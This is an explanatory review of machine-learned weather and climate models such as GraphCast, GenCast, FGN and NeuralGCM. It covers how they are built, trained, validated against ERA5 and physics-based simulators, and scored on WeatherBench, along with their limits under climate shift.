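# Neural weather and climate models as substitutes for physical simulators: how they are validated and where they fail

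## Weather and climate simulators, and what a learned substitute has to do

Weather and climate simulators are computer programs that calculate how the atmosphere changes over time. Weather services use them to forecast the coming days. Climate scientists run closely related programs over decades or centuries of simulated time to estimate how carbon dioxide and other influences alter temperature, rainfall and wind. For most of the field's history, these programs were physics-based models, which solve the equations of motion, heat and moisture. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks on decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere's state some hours ahead from its present state, without solving all of those equations. In their review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) conclude that these learned models now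 rival physics-based ones at forecasts up to about a month ahead, using a fraction of the computation.

A learned model that replaces a physics-based one is called a surrogate. How far to trust it depends on what it is used for. Forecasters can check a forecast for tomorrow against tomorrow's weather, and they can collect thousands of such checks in a few years. Nobody can check a simulation of the 2080s that way. A physics-based model at least rests partly on laws that hold in any climate, whereas a neural network relies on patterns it learned from its training examples.

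### How a physics-based model works

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and stores a few numbers for each, such as wind, temperature and water vapour. The best-known example is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). In slides on its model updates, ECMWF (2025) gives the main version a grid spacing of 9 km and 137 vertical levels. At that spacing about six million columns of air cover the Earth, which makes more than 800 million boxes. ECMWF runs this model four times a day, out to 15 days, as an ensemble of 50 forecasts whose spread expresses the uncertainty. (Older papers compare learned models with a single forecast called HRES. According to ECMWF's *Description of the upgrade*, that forecast now goes by the name of ensemble control.)

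The equations fall into two groups, which ECMWF's *Model Structure* sets out. Diagnostic equations fix relations that hold at any one instant, such as the relation between pressure, density, temperature and height. Prognostic equations give the rate at which wind, surface pressure, temperature and water vapour are changing. The program calculates those rates, moves a short step forward in time, recalculates the rates from the new state, and repeats this until it reaches the end of the forecast. In outline, if x stands for all the numbers in all the boxes and Δt for the time step,

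x(t + Δt) = x(t) + Δt · [D(x) + P(x)]

where D is the change that the equations produce on the grid and P is the effect of everything that happens inside the boxes. The actual scheme is more elaborate. The IFS traces the air arriving at each grid point back to where it came from, a method that stays stable with long time steps and so lets the forecast finish in time to be useful. Models of the land surface, the waves and the ocean run alongside and exchange heat, water and momentum with the air.

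The approximations enter through the term P. The updraughts of a thundercloud are too narrow for a 9 km grid, and raindrops and gusts are far smaller. Modellers therefore write parameterisations, formulas that estimate the average effect of a small process on a grid box from the values the box already holds. ECMWF's *Atmospheric physics* describes the one for deep convection, the tall clouds that bring heavy showers. The scheme does not represent individual clouds. It works out how much energy is available to moist air rising through the column, assumes that convection will use up this energy over a set time, and derives from that how much air the clouds must carry upward. Other schemes cover radiation, cloud water and ice, turbulence, the land surface, and the drag of hills too small for the grid. Radiation takes so much computation that the IFS may do the full calculation only once an hour,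 on a coarser grid, and fill in the values between.

Many of the quantities people look up in a forecast come from this approximate part. In the IFS, the parameterisations produce rainfall, cloud cover and the temperature two metres above the ground. Developers set the parameter values using theory, field measurements and much finer simulations of small areas, according to training slides from ECMWF (2025), and then test the result in short forecasts and long runs. Many combinations of values still yield a plausible model, as Watson-Parris (2020) points out in *Machine learning for weather and climate are worlds apart*, and the response of clouds to warming is particularly sensitive to which ones are chosen.

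### From observations to training data

Every forecast needs a complete starting state, which no instrument supplies. *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million of them available to the IFS, most from some 90 satellite instruments. Satellites detect radiation, from which forecasters infer temperature and humidity. Surface stations measure temperature directly, but they are sparse over oceans, deserts and the poles.

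Data assimilation turns these scattered observations into a full map of the atmosphere. The system takes a short forecast as its first guess and corrects it using the observations, giving more weight to sources that usually have smaller errors. The result, called an analysis, is the best estimate of the atmosphere at one moment. The next forecast starts from it and supplies the next first guess. The analysis mostly follows the observations where they are dense and the model's forecast where they are sparse.

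Daily analyses make an inconsistent historical record because ECMWF keeps improving the system that produces them, most recently with Cycle 50r1, announced on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). A reanalysis avoids this problem by running one fixed version over the old observations. ECMWF's ERA5 uses the version that went into service in March 2016, and provides hourly values on a 31 km grid back to 1940. It combines twelve hours of observations at a time with a short forecast (Christensen, Barker and colleagues, 2026, *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast*). Although the system is fixed, the number of observations it uses rose from about 0.75 million a day in 1979 to about 24 million a day by 2019.

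Neural networks need many complete examples in a uniform format, and ERA5 provided them. Christensen and colleagues credit its coverage, range of variables and open licence with making the shift to machine learning in forecasting possible. According to ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026), most current learned models, including ECMWF's own AIFS, were trained on ERA5. Developers usually start from 1979, around the beginning of the modern satellite era. Thirty-six years at six-hour intervals give roughly 53,000 global states, which include many examples of weather but cover only one short period of climate.

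Learned models still depend on physics-based systems. Beucler and colleagues note that these systems produce the training data and, in most cases, the starting state for each new forecast. Even networks that learn directly from observations use products that involve physical modelling. If the physics-based systems got worse, the learned models would too.

### Starting states and outside conditions

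Weather forecasting is an initial-value problem, in which the later state of the atmosphere is calculated from its present state. Small errors in the starting state grow, so a forecast for a particular day loses nearly all its value after a few weeks. Climate simulation is a boundary-value problem. It estimates the statistics of the weather, such as the average summer temperature or the number of very wet days, which depend mainly on outside conditions: sunlight, greenhouse gases, aerosols (fine airborne particles) and land cover. For a model of the atmosphere alone, sea surface temperature (SST) is also an outside condition. Watson-Parris shows the shift from one kind of problem to the other in temperature projections from a large collection of climate models. Natural variability accounts for most of the uncertainty in the first ten years, then differences between the models become the main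 source, and after about 50 years the main uncertainty is which path emissions will follow.

Physics-based models use much the same equations for weather and climate. Carbon dioxide enters the radiation scheme, so raising it changes the heating and the rest of the model responds. A learned forecasting model may have no input for carbon dioxide. The gas hardly changes over a few days, so leaving it out would not have increased the training error. Beucler and colleagues say that a model used for climate must at least take such influences as explicit inputs, so that an experimenter can vary each one separately.

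Errors that are harmless in a forecast matter in a climate run because they can accumulate. If a model that steps forward six hours at a time adds a spurious 0.001 °C at every step, and nothing corrects it, the error after ten days (40 steps) is 0.04 °C, too small for a forecaster to notice. After a year it is about 1.5 °C. By comparison, a warming trend of 0.2 °C per decade is only about one hundred-thousandth of a degree per step, so training that rewards accuracy over a few days barely penalizes a network for getting the trend wrong.

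The historical record is also limited as training data for climate models because it contains a single run of slow warming, in which greenhouse gases, aerosols and land use all changed together. A network can attribute the effect of one to another and still fit every year of the data. For these reasons, Beucler and colleagues hold that a lower short-range error does not guarantee a smaller bias in the long-run climate or a more accurate response to outside influences. Conversely, Watson-Parris notes that someone who wants only the climate's response to its drivers often doesn't need to reproduce the day-to-day evolution of the atmosphere.

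### What it means to validate a simulator

The word "validation" has been contested in the earth sciences. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true. The model's inputs are never completely known, different models can give the same output, and two errors can cancel so that a faulty model looks correct. Agreement with observations confirms a model only in part, though the confirmation is stronger when the observations are more numerous and varied. A match with past data also doesn't guarantee equal performance in the future, when conditions may have changed.

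The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, asks whether a model is adequate for a purpose. She defines a model as adequate in a given type of use if people who use it in that way, in those circumstances, are very likely to achieve the purpose. Her example is a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level that a hurricane brings, used to predict whether the water at certain places on the US coast will exceed a hazardous level within 48 hours. She also specifies the forecasters, their method and the circumstances, including "a climate like today's". If any of these change, the model's earlier successes may no longer be relevant.

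This account suits learned models well, since few people would claim that a network's weights describe the atmosphere. If the circumstances have occurred many times, a long run of trials can establish that a model is adequate. The difficulty comes when they have not, because someone then has to give a reason why the model should go on working. This is why Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models*, demand that climate models get "the right answer for the right reasons". *Strategic Governance of AI Models in Earth Science* (2026), a white paper on the models that NASA's earth scientists use, likewise proposes a separate test of how a model represents the underlying processes, above all for conditions absent from its training.

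### Three imperfect references

A test also needs a reference to compare the model with. Instrument readings come closest to the real atmosphere, but a thermometer measures the air at one spot, while a model gives the average over a box. In mountains the two can differ widely without either being wrong. Instrument coverage is also uneven. Christensen and colleagues count 20 to 30 surface reports for a stretch of Ethiopia about 700 km square at a typical analysis time.

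Analyses cover the whole globe on a regular grid, which makes them the most convenient reference, but they contain the errors of the system that made them. The same study found that on about 7% of dates, ERA5 has a false patch of warmth some 1,000 km across over the Ethiopian Highlands at 06:00 UTC. A group of weather stations there often skips the 06:00 report and sends one at 09:00, when the day is much hotter. The system accepts readings up to three hours off and treats the late one as a 06:00 reading. A quality check usually rejects it, but occasionally misses it. The researchers noticed the error because GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, kept correctly forecasting temperatures up to 5 °C lower. The error left only small traces in GraphCast's forecasts, even though its training data contained many such cases. Scoring against ERA5 would still have penalized GraphCast for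 these correct forecasts.

Reanalysis also tends to underestimate extremes. When Storm Egon reached the French coast in January 2017, the strongest observed gust was 40.6 m/s, but ERA5 gives 32.7 m/s. ERA6, the 14 km successor that ECMWF expects to begin publishing towards the end of 2027, gives 38.7 m/s, according to *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* by Hersbach, Bell and colleagues. ERA5 is also weak on rainfall and some long-term trends. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a coordinated comparison of learned climate models, acknowledges both weaknesses but still uses ERA5 for training and grading to keep the comparison fair. Models can therefore gain credit for reproducing ERA5's errors.

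Physics-based models are the only reference for climates that have not happened. Their weakness comes from the parameterisations. Ullrich and colleagues call some of the assumptions crude and the resulting biases significant, and they add that most of these models explicitly conserve only mass and, to a lesser degree, energy. The models also disagree about how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Researchers can train a network on some simulations and test it on others they held back, but Beucler and colleagues note that success on this test shows fidelity to the reference model, not to the Earth.

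### Four grades of unfamiliar conditions

In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. Distinguishing four levels of shift is useful for weather and climate, because a model's performance under a mild shift is weak evidence of its performance under a severe one.

The mildest case is an event that is rare but present in the training data, so the network has few examples to learn from. A Category 5 tropical cyclone, the strongest class, is such an event for a network trained on other cyclones of similar strength. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2024) includes such a network, a version of the learned model FourCastNet trained on the whole ERA5 record from 1979 to 2015.

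Some events are unprecedented in one place but have counterparts elsewhere. On 16 April 2024 a storm dropped 144 mm of rain on Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth, and up to 259.5 mm elsewhere in the United Arab Emirates (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*). That was roughly twice the regional maximum in the training data, yet GraphCast and AIFS forecast the storm up to eight days ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, attribute this to similar storms in other regions, a transfer they call translocation. Their explanation concerns a single storm, but it shows that "unprecedented" is ambiguous, because a local record need not lie outside a global model's training data, as *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme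 Weather* (2026) observes.

A network must extrapolate to forecast an event stronger than any in its training data, anywhere on Earth. Natural examples are hard to identify with confidence, so Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues created a test by removing every Category 3 to 5 storm from the training data. In the published version of their cyclone study, they report that the network could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms.

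A changed climate differs in kind from all of these because it affects every day of a simulation, not just the exceptional ones. Each temperature in a warmer world might fall within the range that some place has already recorded, but the combination would still be new, with warm seas everywhere at once under air with a different composition. One experiment in the AIMIP comparison raises the sea surface temperature by the same amount across the globe. Beucler and colleagues report that the learned models diverge from one another in tests of this sort, although several of them reproduce the main features of the recent climate. No year in the observed record has had such an ocean, so measurements cannot show which model is closest.

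## How the learned models work and what they cost to run

A physics-based model takes many short time steps to forecast six hours ahead, while GraphCast takes one. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes the model in enough detail to follow a single forecast from start to finish. Google DeepMind has since built more accurate models, but they keep much of the same structure.

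### One six-hour step in GraphCast

GraphCast works on a latitude-longitude grid of 1,038,240 points spaced 0.25° apart, or about 28 km at the equator. At each point it stores five surface quantities: temperature at two metres above the ground, two components of the wind at ten metres, sea-level pressure and rainfall. It also stores six quantities at each of 37 pressure levels: temperature, humidity, three components of the wind, and geopotential, which measures how high the level lies. That makes 227 values per point and about 236 million for the globe.

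Each step takes two of these states as input, the current one and the one from six hours before. In early experiments two states worked better than one, and a third did not help enough to justify the extra memory. The network also receives information that does not need to be forecast, such as the incoming sunlight, the time of day and year, the height of the ground, and whether a point is land or sea, but it does not receive carbon dioxide levels.

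The first part of the network, the encoder, moves this information from the grid to a mesh. Points on a latitude-longitude grid crowd together near the poles, so Lam and colleagues built a more even mesh. They started with an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces, and split every triangle into four, six times in a row. The resulting mesh has 40,962 nodes spread almost uniformly around the sphere. The encoder condenses the values of the grid points near each node into 512 numbers. These numbers have no assigned physical meaning, and training determines what they represent. This internal representation, called a latent space, holds about 21 million numbers in GraphCast, less than a tenth as many as one full weather state.

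The second part, the processor, passes information between the nodes along connecting lines called edges. If an edge e runs from a sending node s to a receiving node r, one round of this message passing is

m = f(e, v_s, v_r)
v_r ← v_r + g(v_r, Σ m)
e ← e + m

where v_s and v_r are the numbers stored at the two nodes, f and g are small neural networks, and the sum covers all the messages arriving at r. GraphCast performs 16 rounds, each with its own f and g. The mesh keeps the edges from every stage of the splitting, so the shortest join neighbours roughly 110 km apart and the longest span about 7,000 km. A few rounds are therefore enough to carry information around the world. In the real atmosphere winds and waves limit how far an influence can travel in six hours, but nothing in this design imposes such a limit.

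Finally, the decoder returns to the grid. Each grid point reads the three mesh nodes around it and produces 227 numbers, which are the predicted changes over six hours. The program adds them to the current state to get the next one:

X(t + 6 h) = X(t) + Y

The model then takes the new state and the current one as inputs for the next step. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast. A long forecast in which the model's output becomes its next input is called a rollout.

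### Training on one step and on several

Training sets the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside f, g and the other components. GraphCast has 36.7 million of them. Lam and colleagues adjusted them repeatedly to reduce a weighted squared error against ERA5, which for grid point i and variable j is

s_j · w_j · a_i · (forecast − ERA5)²

They summed this over the variables and averaged it over points, time steps and forecasts. The factor a_i is the area a point represents. The factor s_j puts all the variables on a common scale, using the typical size of their six-hour changes. The developers chose the weight w_j. For the upper-air variables they made it proportional to pressure, so dense air near the ground counts most and everything from the 50 hPa level upward, in the stratosphere, contributes only 0.66% of the total. Among the surface variables, temperature has ten times the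 weight of each of the others. These weights favour the network's accuracy for some variables and heights at the expense of others, and the equations of motion contain no such weights.

A network trained only on single steps receives real analyses as inputs during training, but in a rollout its inputs from the second step onward are its own slightly wrong forecasts. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a distribution shift that can worsen with every step. Lam and colleagues dealt with it by training GraphCast in two stages. For 300,000 updates, GraphCast forecast a single step. For another 11,000, it forecast 2 and eventually 12 steps in a row, or three days, and they backpropagated the error through the whole chain. This improved the longer forecasts but also made them smoother, because forecasting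 the average of all the possible outcomes gives the lowest expected squared error.

Later models can work without this second stage. Google DeepMind trained GenCast without feeding it its own output, and GenCast's successor, FGN, benefits from multi-step training but works without it.

### Where the rollout takes place

Descriptions of weather models use the word "latent" for quite different designs. In every six-hour step, GraphCast encodes the weather state into a latent space and decodes it back into physical fields. Anyone can inspect these fields, and the next step starts from them.

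Microsoft's Aurora also works on the physical fields, according to the survey of earlier models by Kuzhamuratov, Zhirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Marchuk*. Its developers call it a foundation model because they first trained one large network on a broad mixture of atmospheric data, then trained it further for particular tasks, including forecasts of air pollution and ocean waves.

LaDCast (Zhuang and Duraisamy, 2025), by contrast, stays in the latent space for the whole forecast. It uses an autoencoder, trained beforehand, in which one network compresses a weather state and another, the decoder, reconstructs it. On a coarse 1.5° grid, the autoencoder reduces about 2.4 million numbers to 37,800. A separate network then forecasts the compressed states, four at a time, each six hours apart. The decoder is needed only to recover variables such as temperature or wind. Forecasting compressed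 states saves a great deal of computation, but information lost in compression is also missing from the forecast. Zhuang and Duraisamy identify this loss as a main source of error.

The autoencoder also becomes less accurate in the years after its training data ends in 2017. Its error in reconstructing sea-level pressure was 10% larger in 2022 than in 2018. The temperature error also grew noticeably, while the errors for wind and humidity held steady. The test involves no forecasting, so the decline comes from the representation itself. Five years is too short to tell whether the warming climate or ordinary variation caused the decline.

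The Marchuk model reuses LaDCast's autoencoder with a smaller forecasting network, which takes in one day of weather and predicts the next four in a single pass. Its forecasts extend to 30 days. MD-1.5, a University of Maryland climate emulator described in *AIMIP Phase 1*, also steps forward in a latent space, but one month at a time. Its developers trained the autoencoder and forecasting network together so that the compressed representation would suit both forecasting and reconstruction.

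NVIDIA's cBottle generates each snapshot of the atmosphere from random noise, given the sea surface temperature and a few other conditions, without a rollout. Because no output becomes an input, errors cannot accumulate. But consecutive snapshots are unconnected, so their monthly averages vary too little from one month to the next. For AIMIP, the developers therefore made the random noise change gradually, so that its correlation halves every 24 hours. The resulting sequences look smooth, but *AIMIP Phase 1* cautions that this is not expected to produce correct atmospheric dynamics. cBottle can therefore be used to estimate how often a kind of weather occurs, but not to study how one day's weather leads to the next.

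### Learned against downsampled latent spaces

Kossaifi and colleagues at NVIDIA tested how much the choice of latent space matters. Their model, ATLAS, compresses the atmosphere simply by interpolating each variable from the 0.25° grid to a 1° grid with one-sixteenth as many points. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, forecasts the change over six hours on the coarse grid. A decoder then computes the corresponding change on the fine grid, using the previous fine-grid state as an additional input.

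For comparison, they built an autoencoder that also compresses 16-fold, tuned it to minimize reconstruction error, and trained forecasting networks in its latent space. The forecasts were competitive at 6 and 12 hours, but over longer rollouts their errors grew faster than those of the downsampled version, and they fell behind ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. A second variant, which compressed the changes in the weather instead of the weather itself, had a lower reconstruction error than the first, but its forecast errors grew even faster.

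Kossaifi and colleagues attribute this to what the encoder does to the data. A standard autoencoder mixes temperature, wind and humidity into shared channels. In their early experiments, this produced spurious fine-scale detail and could place two consecutive weather states far apart in the latent space, which makes the change between them harder for the forecasting network to learn. Interpolation discards only small features, which are predictable for a few hours at most, and preserves the rest.

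This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The ATLAS decoder receives the previous fine-grid state and the competing autoencoder does not, so the two systems differ in more than their latent spaces. The result also doesn't rule out learned latent spaces in general, since LaDCast runs for 15 days in one and Marchuk for 30. Both produce several time steps per pass, so they feed their output back as input less often. LaDCast needs 15 passes for a 15-day forecast, while ATLAS needs 60. MD-1.5 addresses the same weakness differently, through joint training. A low error after 12 hours is weak evidence of how such a model will behave after 60 steps.

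### Producing an ensemble

GraphCast gives one forecast, but an ensemble needs many that differ in realistic ways. One way to get them is to change the starting state slightly and run the same network again. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, tried this with a network trained on squared error. The individual forecasts were still blurred, and the ensemble was overconfident.

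Their main model, GenCast, uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators. Price and colleagues added random noise to real 12-hour changes in the weather and trained the network to recover the original changes, given the two preceding states. For each 12 hours of a forecast, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in 20 stages, which takes 39 evaluations of the network. It then adds the resulting change to the current state. A 15-day forecast has 30 such steps and needs 1,170 evaluations. Repeating the forecast from different noise gives another member of the ensemble.

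The network still trains on squared error, so at every stage it outputs an average, but only over outcomes compatible with the partly denoised state. As the noise disappears, the range of outcomes narrows until one specific weather state remains.

GenCast uses a 12-hour step because of its training data. ERA5 takes in observations in 12-hour blocks, and changes within a block differ statistically from changes that cross into the next. A network with a six-hour step has to learn both kinds, while GenCast has to learn only the second because its step always crosses into the next block.

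FGN takes another route. Google also uses the name WeatherNext 2 for it. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, trained it directly on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which grades a whole ensemble against what happened. For ensemble members x and an outcome y,

CRPS = average of |x − y| − ½ · average of |x − x′|

where x and x′ are two members drawn at random. The first term measures how far the members miss, and the second gives credit for spread. Suppose that tomorrow will be either 0 °C or 10 °C, with equal chances. A single forecast of 5 °C always misses by 5 and has no spread, so it scores 5. An ensemble with half its members at 0 °C and half at 10 °C also misses by 5 on average, but two random members differ by 5 on average, so the score is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. Lower is better. Squared error would have favoured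 the forecast of 5 °C, which is a temperature that will not occur.

FGN computes two members per training example, and training adjusts the network to lower their CRPS. The randomness comes from 32 numbers, drawn afresh at every step, which alter the network's calculations in the same way everywhere on Earth. Training applies the CRPS to each place and variable separately, so a network could score well at every point and still produce maps in which neighbouring points are inconsistent. Using so few random numbers, and the same ones everywhere, prevents this because the members can differ only in ways that involve the whole map. Alet and colleagues also trained four separate networks and took a quarter of the ensemble from each, to represent uncertainty about the model itself.

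A CRPS-trained model can also use many random numbers and still produce coherent forecasts. One version of ATLAS uses 3,328 and adds a second score that compares the strength of features at each size, from continents down to storms. *ArchesWeatherGen* (Couairon, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses two networks. The first makes an ordinary single forecast, and the second, trained with a relative of diffusion called flow matching, turns it into realistic samples. This split reduces the computation needed for training.

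### Hybrid models and climate emulators

NeuralGCM, from Google Research, keeps the equations that a physics-based model solves on its grid (the term D) and replaces the parameterisations (the term P) with a neural network. *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2024) describes an equation solver that lets training trace errors backwards through it. Earlier hybrid models learned P separately and then inserted it into an existing simulator, and the combination often became unstable or drifted. NeuralGCM's network learns while connected to the solver, on rollouts that lengthen from six hours to as much as five days.

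The network handles one column of air at a time and uses the same parameters for every column. Its inputs are the column's state, the horizontal gradients there, sunlight, sea ice and sea surface temperature. Only the solver computes how winds carry heat and moisture between columns. Kochkov and colleagues expected this local design to cope better with unfamiliar conditions, and they compared versions of NeuralGCM and GraphCast trained on data up to 2017. Over the next five years, GraphCast's error rose with distance from the training period, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend. Five years of slight climate change is a mild but relevant test. *Neural general circulation models for modeling precipitation* describes a January 2026 version that learns rainfall from observations and then derives evaporation from the column's water balance.

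Other climate emulators have no equation solver. ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, steps forward six hours at a time on a 1° grid with eight layers of air. The ocean influences the simulation through its surface temperature, which the program resets to the prescribed value at each step. The version in AIMIP omits carbon dioxide as an input, as the rules of the comparison require, because a network can use the gas's steady rise to infer the date and memorise when particular events happened.

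DLESyM, from the University of Washington and NVIDIA, couples an atmosphere network to an ocean network and tracks only a handful of variables. In AIMIP, prescribed sea surface temperatures replace the ocean network. The atmosphere network is trained to minimise errors over just 24 hours. *AIMIP Phase 1* explains that emulators are generally trained on such short spans because climate statistics emerge only from a very large number of weather states, so training on them directly would take too much computation. Any accuracy such an emulator has over decades therefore comes indirectly, from training on hours or days.

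### Run time and training cost

The main argument for surrogates is that they take less computation to run than physical simulators. The table gives developers' figures for four forecasting models. TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks, and the H100 is one of NVIDIA's.

| Model | Grid | Time for one forecast on one chip | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 0.25° | 10 days in under 1 minute (TPU v4) | about 4 weeks on 32 chips |
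| GenCast | 0.25° | 15 days in about 8 minutes (TPU v5) | about 5 days on 32 chips |
| FGN | 0.25° | 15 days in just under 1 minute (TPU v5p) | 490 chip-days for each of 4 networks |
| LaDCast (largest version) | 1.5° | 15 days in under 1 minute (H100) | about 54 chip-days, 49 of them for the autoencoder |

For comparison, Lam and colleagues report that in 2022 ECMWF needed about an hour on 11,664 processor cores for the ten-day HRES forecast. GraphCast is much faster, but HRES produced a more detailed forecast. It used a 0.1° grid, with about six times as many columns of air as GraphCast's, and 137 vertical levels instead of 37. GraphCast also ran on a chip built for neural networks, which does far more arithmetic per second than a processor core.

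The coarse grid matters even more in the speed figures for climate simulation. Kochkov and colleagues report that NeuralGCM, at a spacing of 1.4°, simulates 70,000 days in 24 hours on a single TPU. X-SHiELD, a physics-based model fine enough to simulate large thunderclouds directly, simulates 19 days in the same time on 13,824 cores. They attribute the saving to NeuralGCM's grid, which is 8 to 40 times coarser than those of such models. The learned component improves accuracy on the coarse grid, where conventional parameterisations do less well.

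Among learned models, the method of generating an ensemble has the largest effect on speed. Kossaifi and colleagues timed several models on the same chip, an NVIDIA A100. GenCast took 140 seconds per 12-hour step. The diffusion version of ATLAS took 88 seconds per six-hour step, so it is slower than GenCast over the same forecast period, although Kossaifi and colleagues describe ATLAS as needing less compute. The CRPS-trained version of ATLAS took 3.3 seconds per step because it evaluates its network once instead of many times. FGN also evaluates its network once per step. It is more than three times the size of GenCast and produces twice as many time steps, yet it finishes a forecast eight times faster.

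A model is trained only once, but training takes a lot of compute. Four weeks on 32 chips is about 900 chip-days, as much chip time as GraphCast would need for 1.3 million ten-day forecasts. The compute per forecast, with training included, therefore depends on how much the model is used. Published training figures can also understate the compute a model needs. Zhuang and Duraisamy emphasise that LaDCast's forecasting network took only 5.3 chip-days to train, but it cannot work without an autoencoder that took nine times as many. By their conversion, ArchesWeatherGen needed 10.3 chip-days in total at the same resolution.

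Learned models' low compute requirements matter most when a task needs many simulations. Kuzhamuratov and colleagues note that operational ensembles for forecasts two to six weeks ahead have at most 51 members, while theoretical work suggests that 100 to 200 are needed to represent the uncertainty. Marchuk produces 50 forecasts of 30 days in 7.5 minutes on one H100 GPU, compared with 45 minutes for the largest LaDCast model. Neither time includes encoding and decoding, and the 1.5° grid has only one thirty-sixth as many points as GraphCast's. Learned models are also simpler to maintain because they have less code. Kochkov and colleagues count 5,417 lines in GraphCast and 376,578 in FV3, a physics-based model from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

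### Dependence on physics-based analyses

These run times do not include producing the physics-based analyses that supply the training data and starting states. ERA5 is not enough for daily forecasting because it is not available in real time. Alet and colleagues therefore trained FGN first on ERA5 and then on ECMWF's operational analyses, the kind of data it starts from in daily use.

Smith, Pope and colleagues (2026), in the NOAA-led study *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning*, call the reliance on traditional analyses a fundamental limitation of their own model and of most others. They also tested whether good analyses matter more in training or at the start of a forecast. They trained one network on NOAA's global analyses and a second, Nested-EAGLE, on the same data except over the contiguous United States, where it received analyses from a finer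 regional system. The regional analyses have 30 to 48% smaller errors near the ground. Nested-EAGLE forecast near-ground wind and temperature in the United States more accurately than the first network for about six days, as measured against weather stations.

Smith and colleagues then swapped the starting states. Given only the poorer global analysis, Nested-EAGLE recovered its usual accuracy for wind within one six-hour step. Its temperature forecasts took a little longer to recover and kept a small bias in the mountains, where the two systems assume different ground heights. The other network, given the better regional analysis, lost the benefit almost immediately. The improvement had therefore come from the training data, and the network had in effect learned to correct the global analysis. The test covers one country and quantities close to the ground, where the two analyses differ most.

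A network would learn any consistent error in its training analyses by the same mechanism. An occasional error, such as ERA5's false warm patch over Ethiopia, has less effect on what the network learns.

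## Average forecast scores on past years

The most widely quoted evidence for learned weather models is their average error over past years left out of training. In 2020, when researchers released the first version of the WeatherBench test, neural networks scored far worse than physics-based models. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) found that several neural networks had lower errors than HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast.

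### The standard test

WeatherBench 2 consists of data, scoring code and reference forecasts that anyone can download. Rasp and colleagues based it on the procedures that weather services already use. Each model makes 732 forecasts, starting from 00:00 and 12:00 UTC on every day of 2020. The code averages the forecasts onto a common 1.5° grid so that models with coarse grids are not penalized for lacking fine detail. It weights each grid point by the area it represents and leaves out points where a pressure level would lie inside a mountain.

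The main results cover eight quantities. Four describe the air above the ground: geopotential at 500 hPa, which shows the large-scale pattern of highs and lows, and temperature, humidity and wind somewhat lower down. The other four are temperature, wind, pressure and rainfall at the surface. Models trained on ERA5 are scored against ERA5. HRES and the other operational ECMWF forecasts are scored against ECMWF's operational analyses because they start from those analyses, and if they were scored against ERA5 they would already have an error at the start of the forecast.

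One year is enough for stable average scores, and when Rasp and colleagues repeated the comparison on 2018, the differences between models were much the same. But a year contains too few hurricanes or severe heatwaves to rank models on how well they forecast them. The test year, 2020, is only a few years after the training data and has almost the same climate, so a good average is evidence about ordinary weather in the near future. Because the 2020 scores are public, developers can favour designs that happen to do well on that year, which gradually makes it a less independent test.

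### Four scores

Root mean square error (RMSE) measures the typical size of a miss. For a forecast f, a reference value o and an area weight w,

RMSE = √( average of w · (f − o)² )

where the average runs over all grid points and dates. Evaluators calculate it separately for each variable, height and lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks).

The anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) compares patterns. It first subtracts the climatology c, the usual value for that place, date and hour, from both the forecast and the reference. WeatherBench 2 uses averages for 1990–2019. With f′ = f − c and o′ = o − c,

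ACC = Σ w·f′·o′ / √( Σ w·f′² · Σ w·o′² )

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast that only repeats the climatology counts as 0. When the score is below 0.6, ECMWF considers the predicted positions of large weather systems no longer useful to forecasters. The score doesn't measure the strength of anomalies, so a forecast that put every anomaly in the right place but at half its real strength would still score 1.

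Evaluators also use the CRPS, which FGN's developers used for training, to score finished ensembles. It is the members' average distance from what happened, minus half the average distance between two members. A single forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is its average absolute error, and evaluators can compare single forecasts and ensembles on the same scale.

The spread-skill ratio is a check on an ensemble's calibration. It is the typical spread of the members around their average, divided by the RMSE of that average. A ratio of 1 means the spread is about as large as it should be. If the members typically differ from their average by 1 °C and the average has an RMSE of 2 °C, the ratio is 0.5 and the ensemble is overconfident. Rasp and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the global ratio, which can be near 1 even when the ensemble is too wide in some regions and too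 narrow in others.

### The GraphCast and GenCast results

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on weather from 2018, using 1,380 targets, each a combination of one variable, one height and one lead time of up to ten days. GraphCast had the lower RMSE on 90.3% of them. Most of the exceptions were in the stratosphere, which had very little weight in training. Without the two highest levels, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining 1,180 targets. For geopotential at 500 hPa, its RMSE was about 7 to 14% lower than that of HRES.

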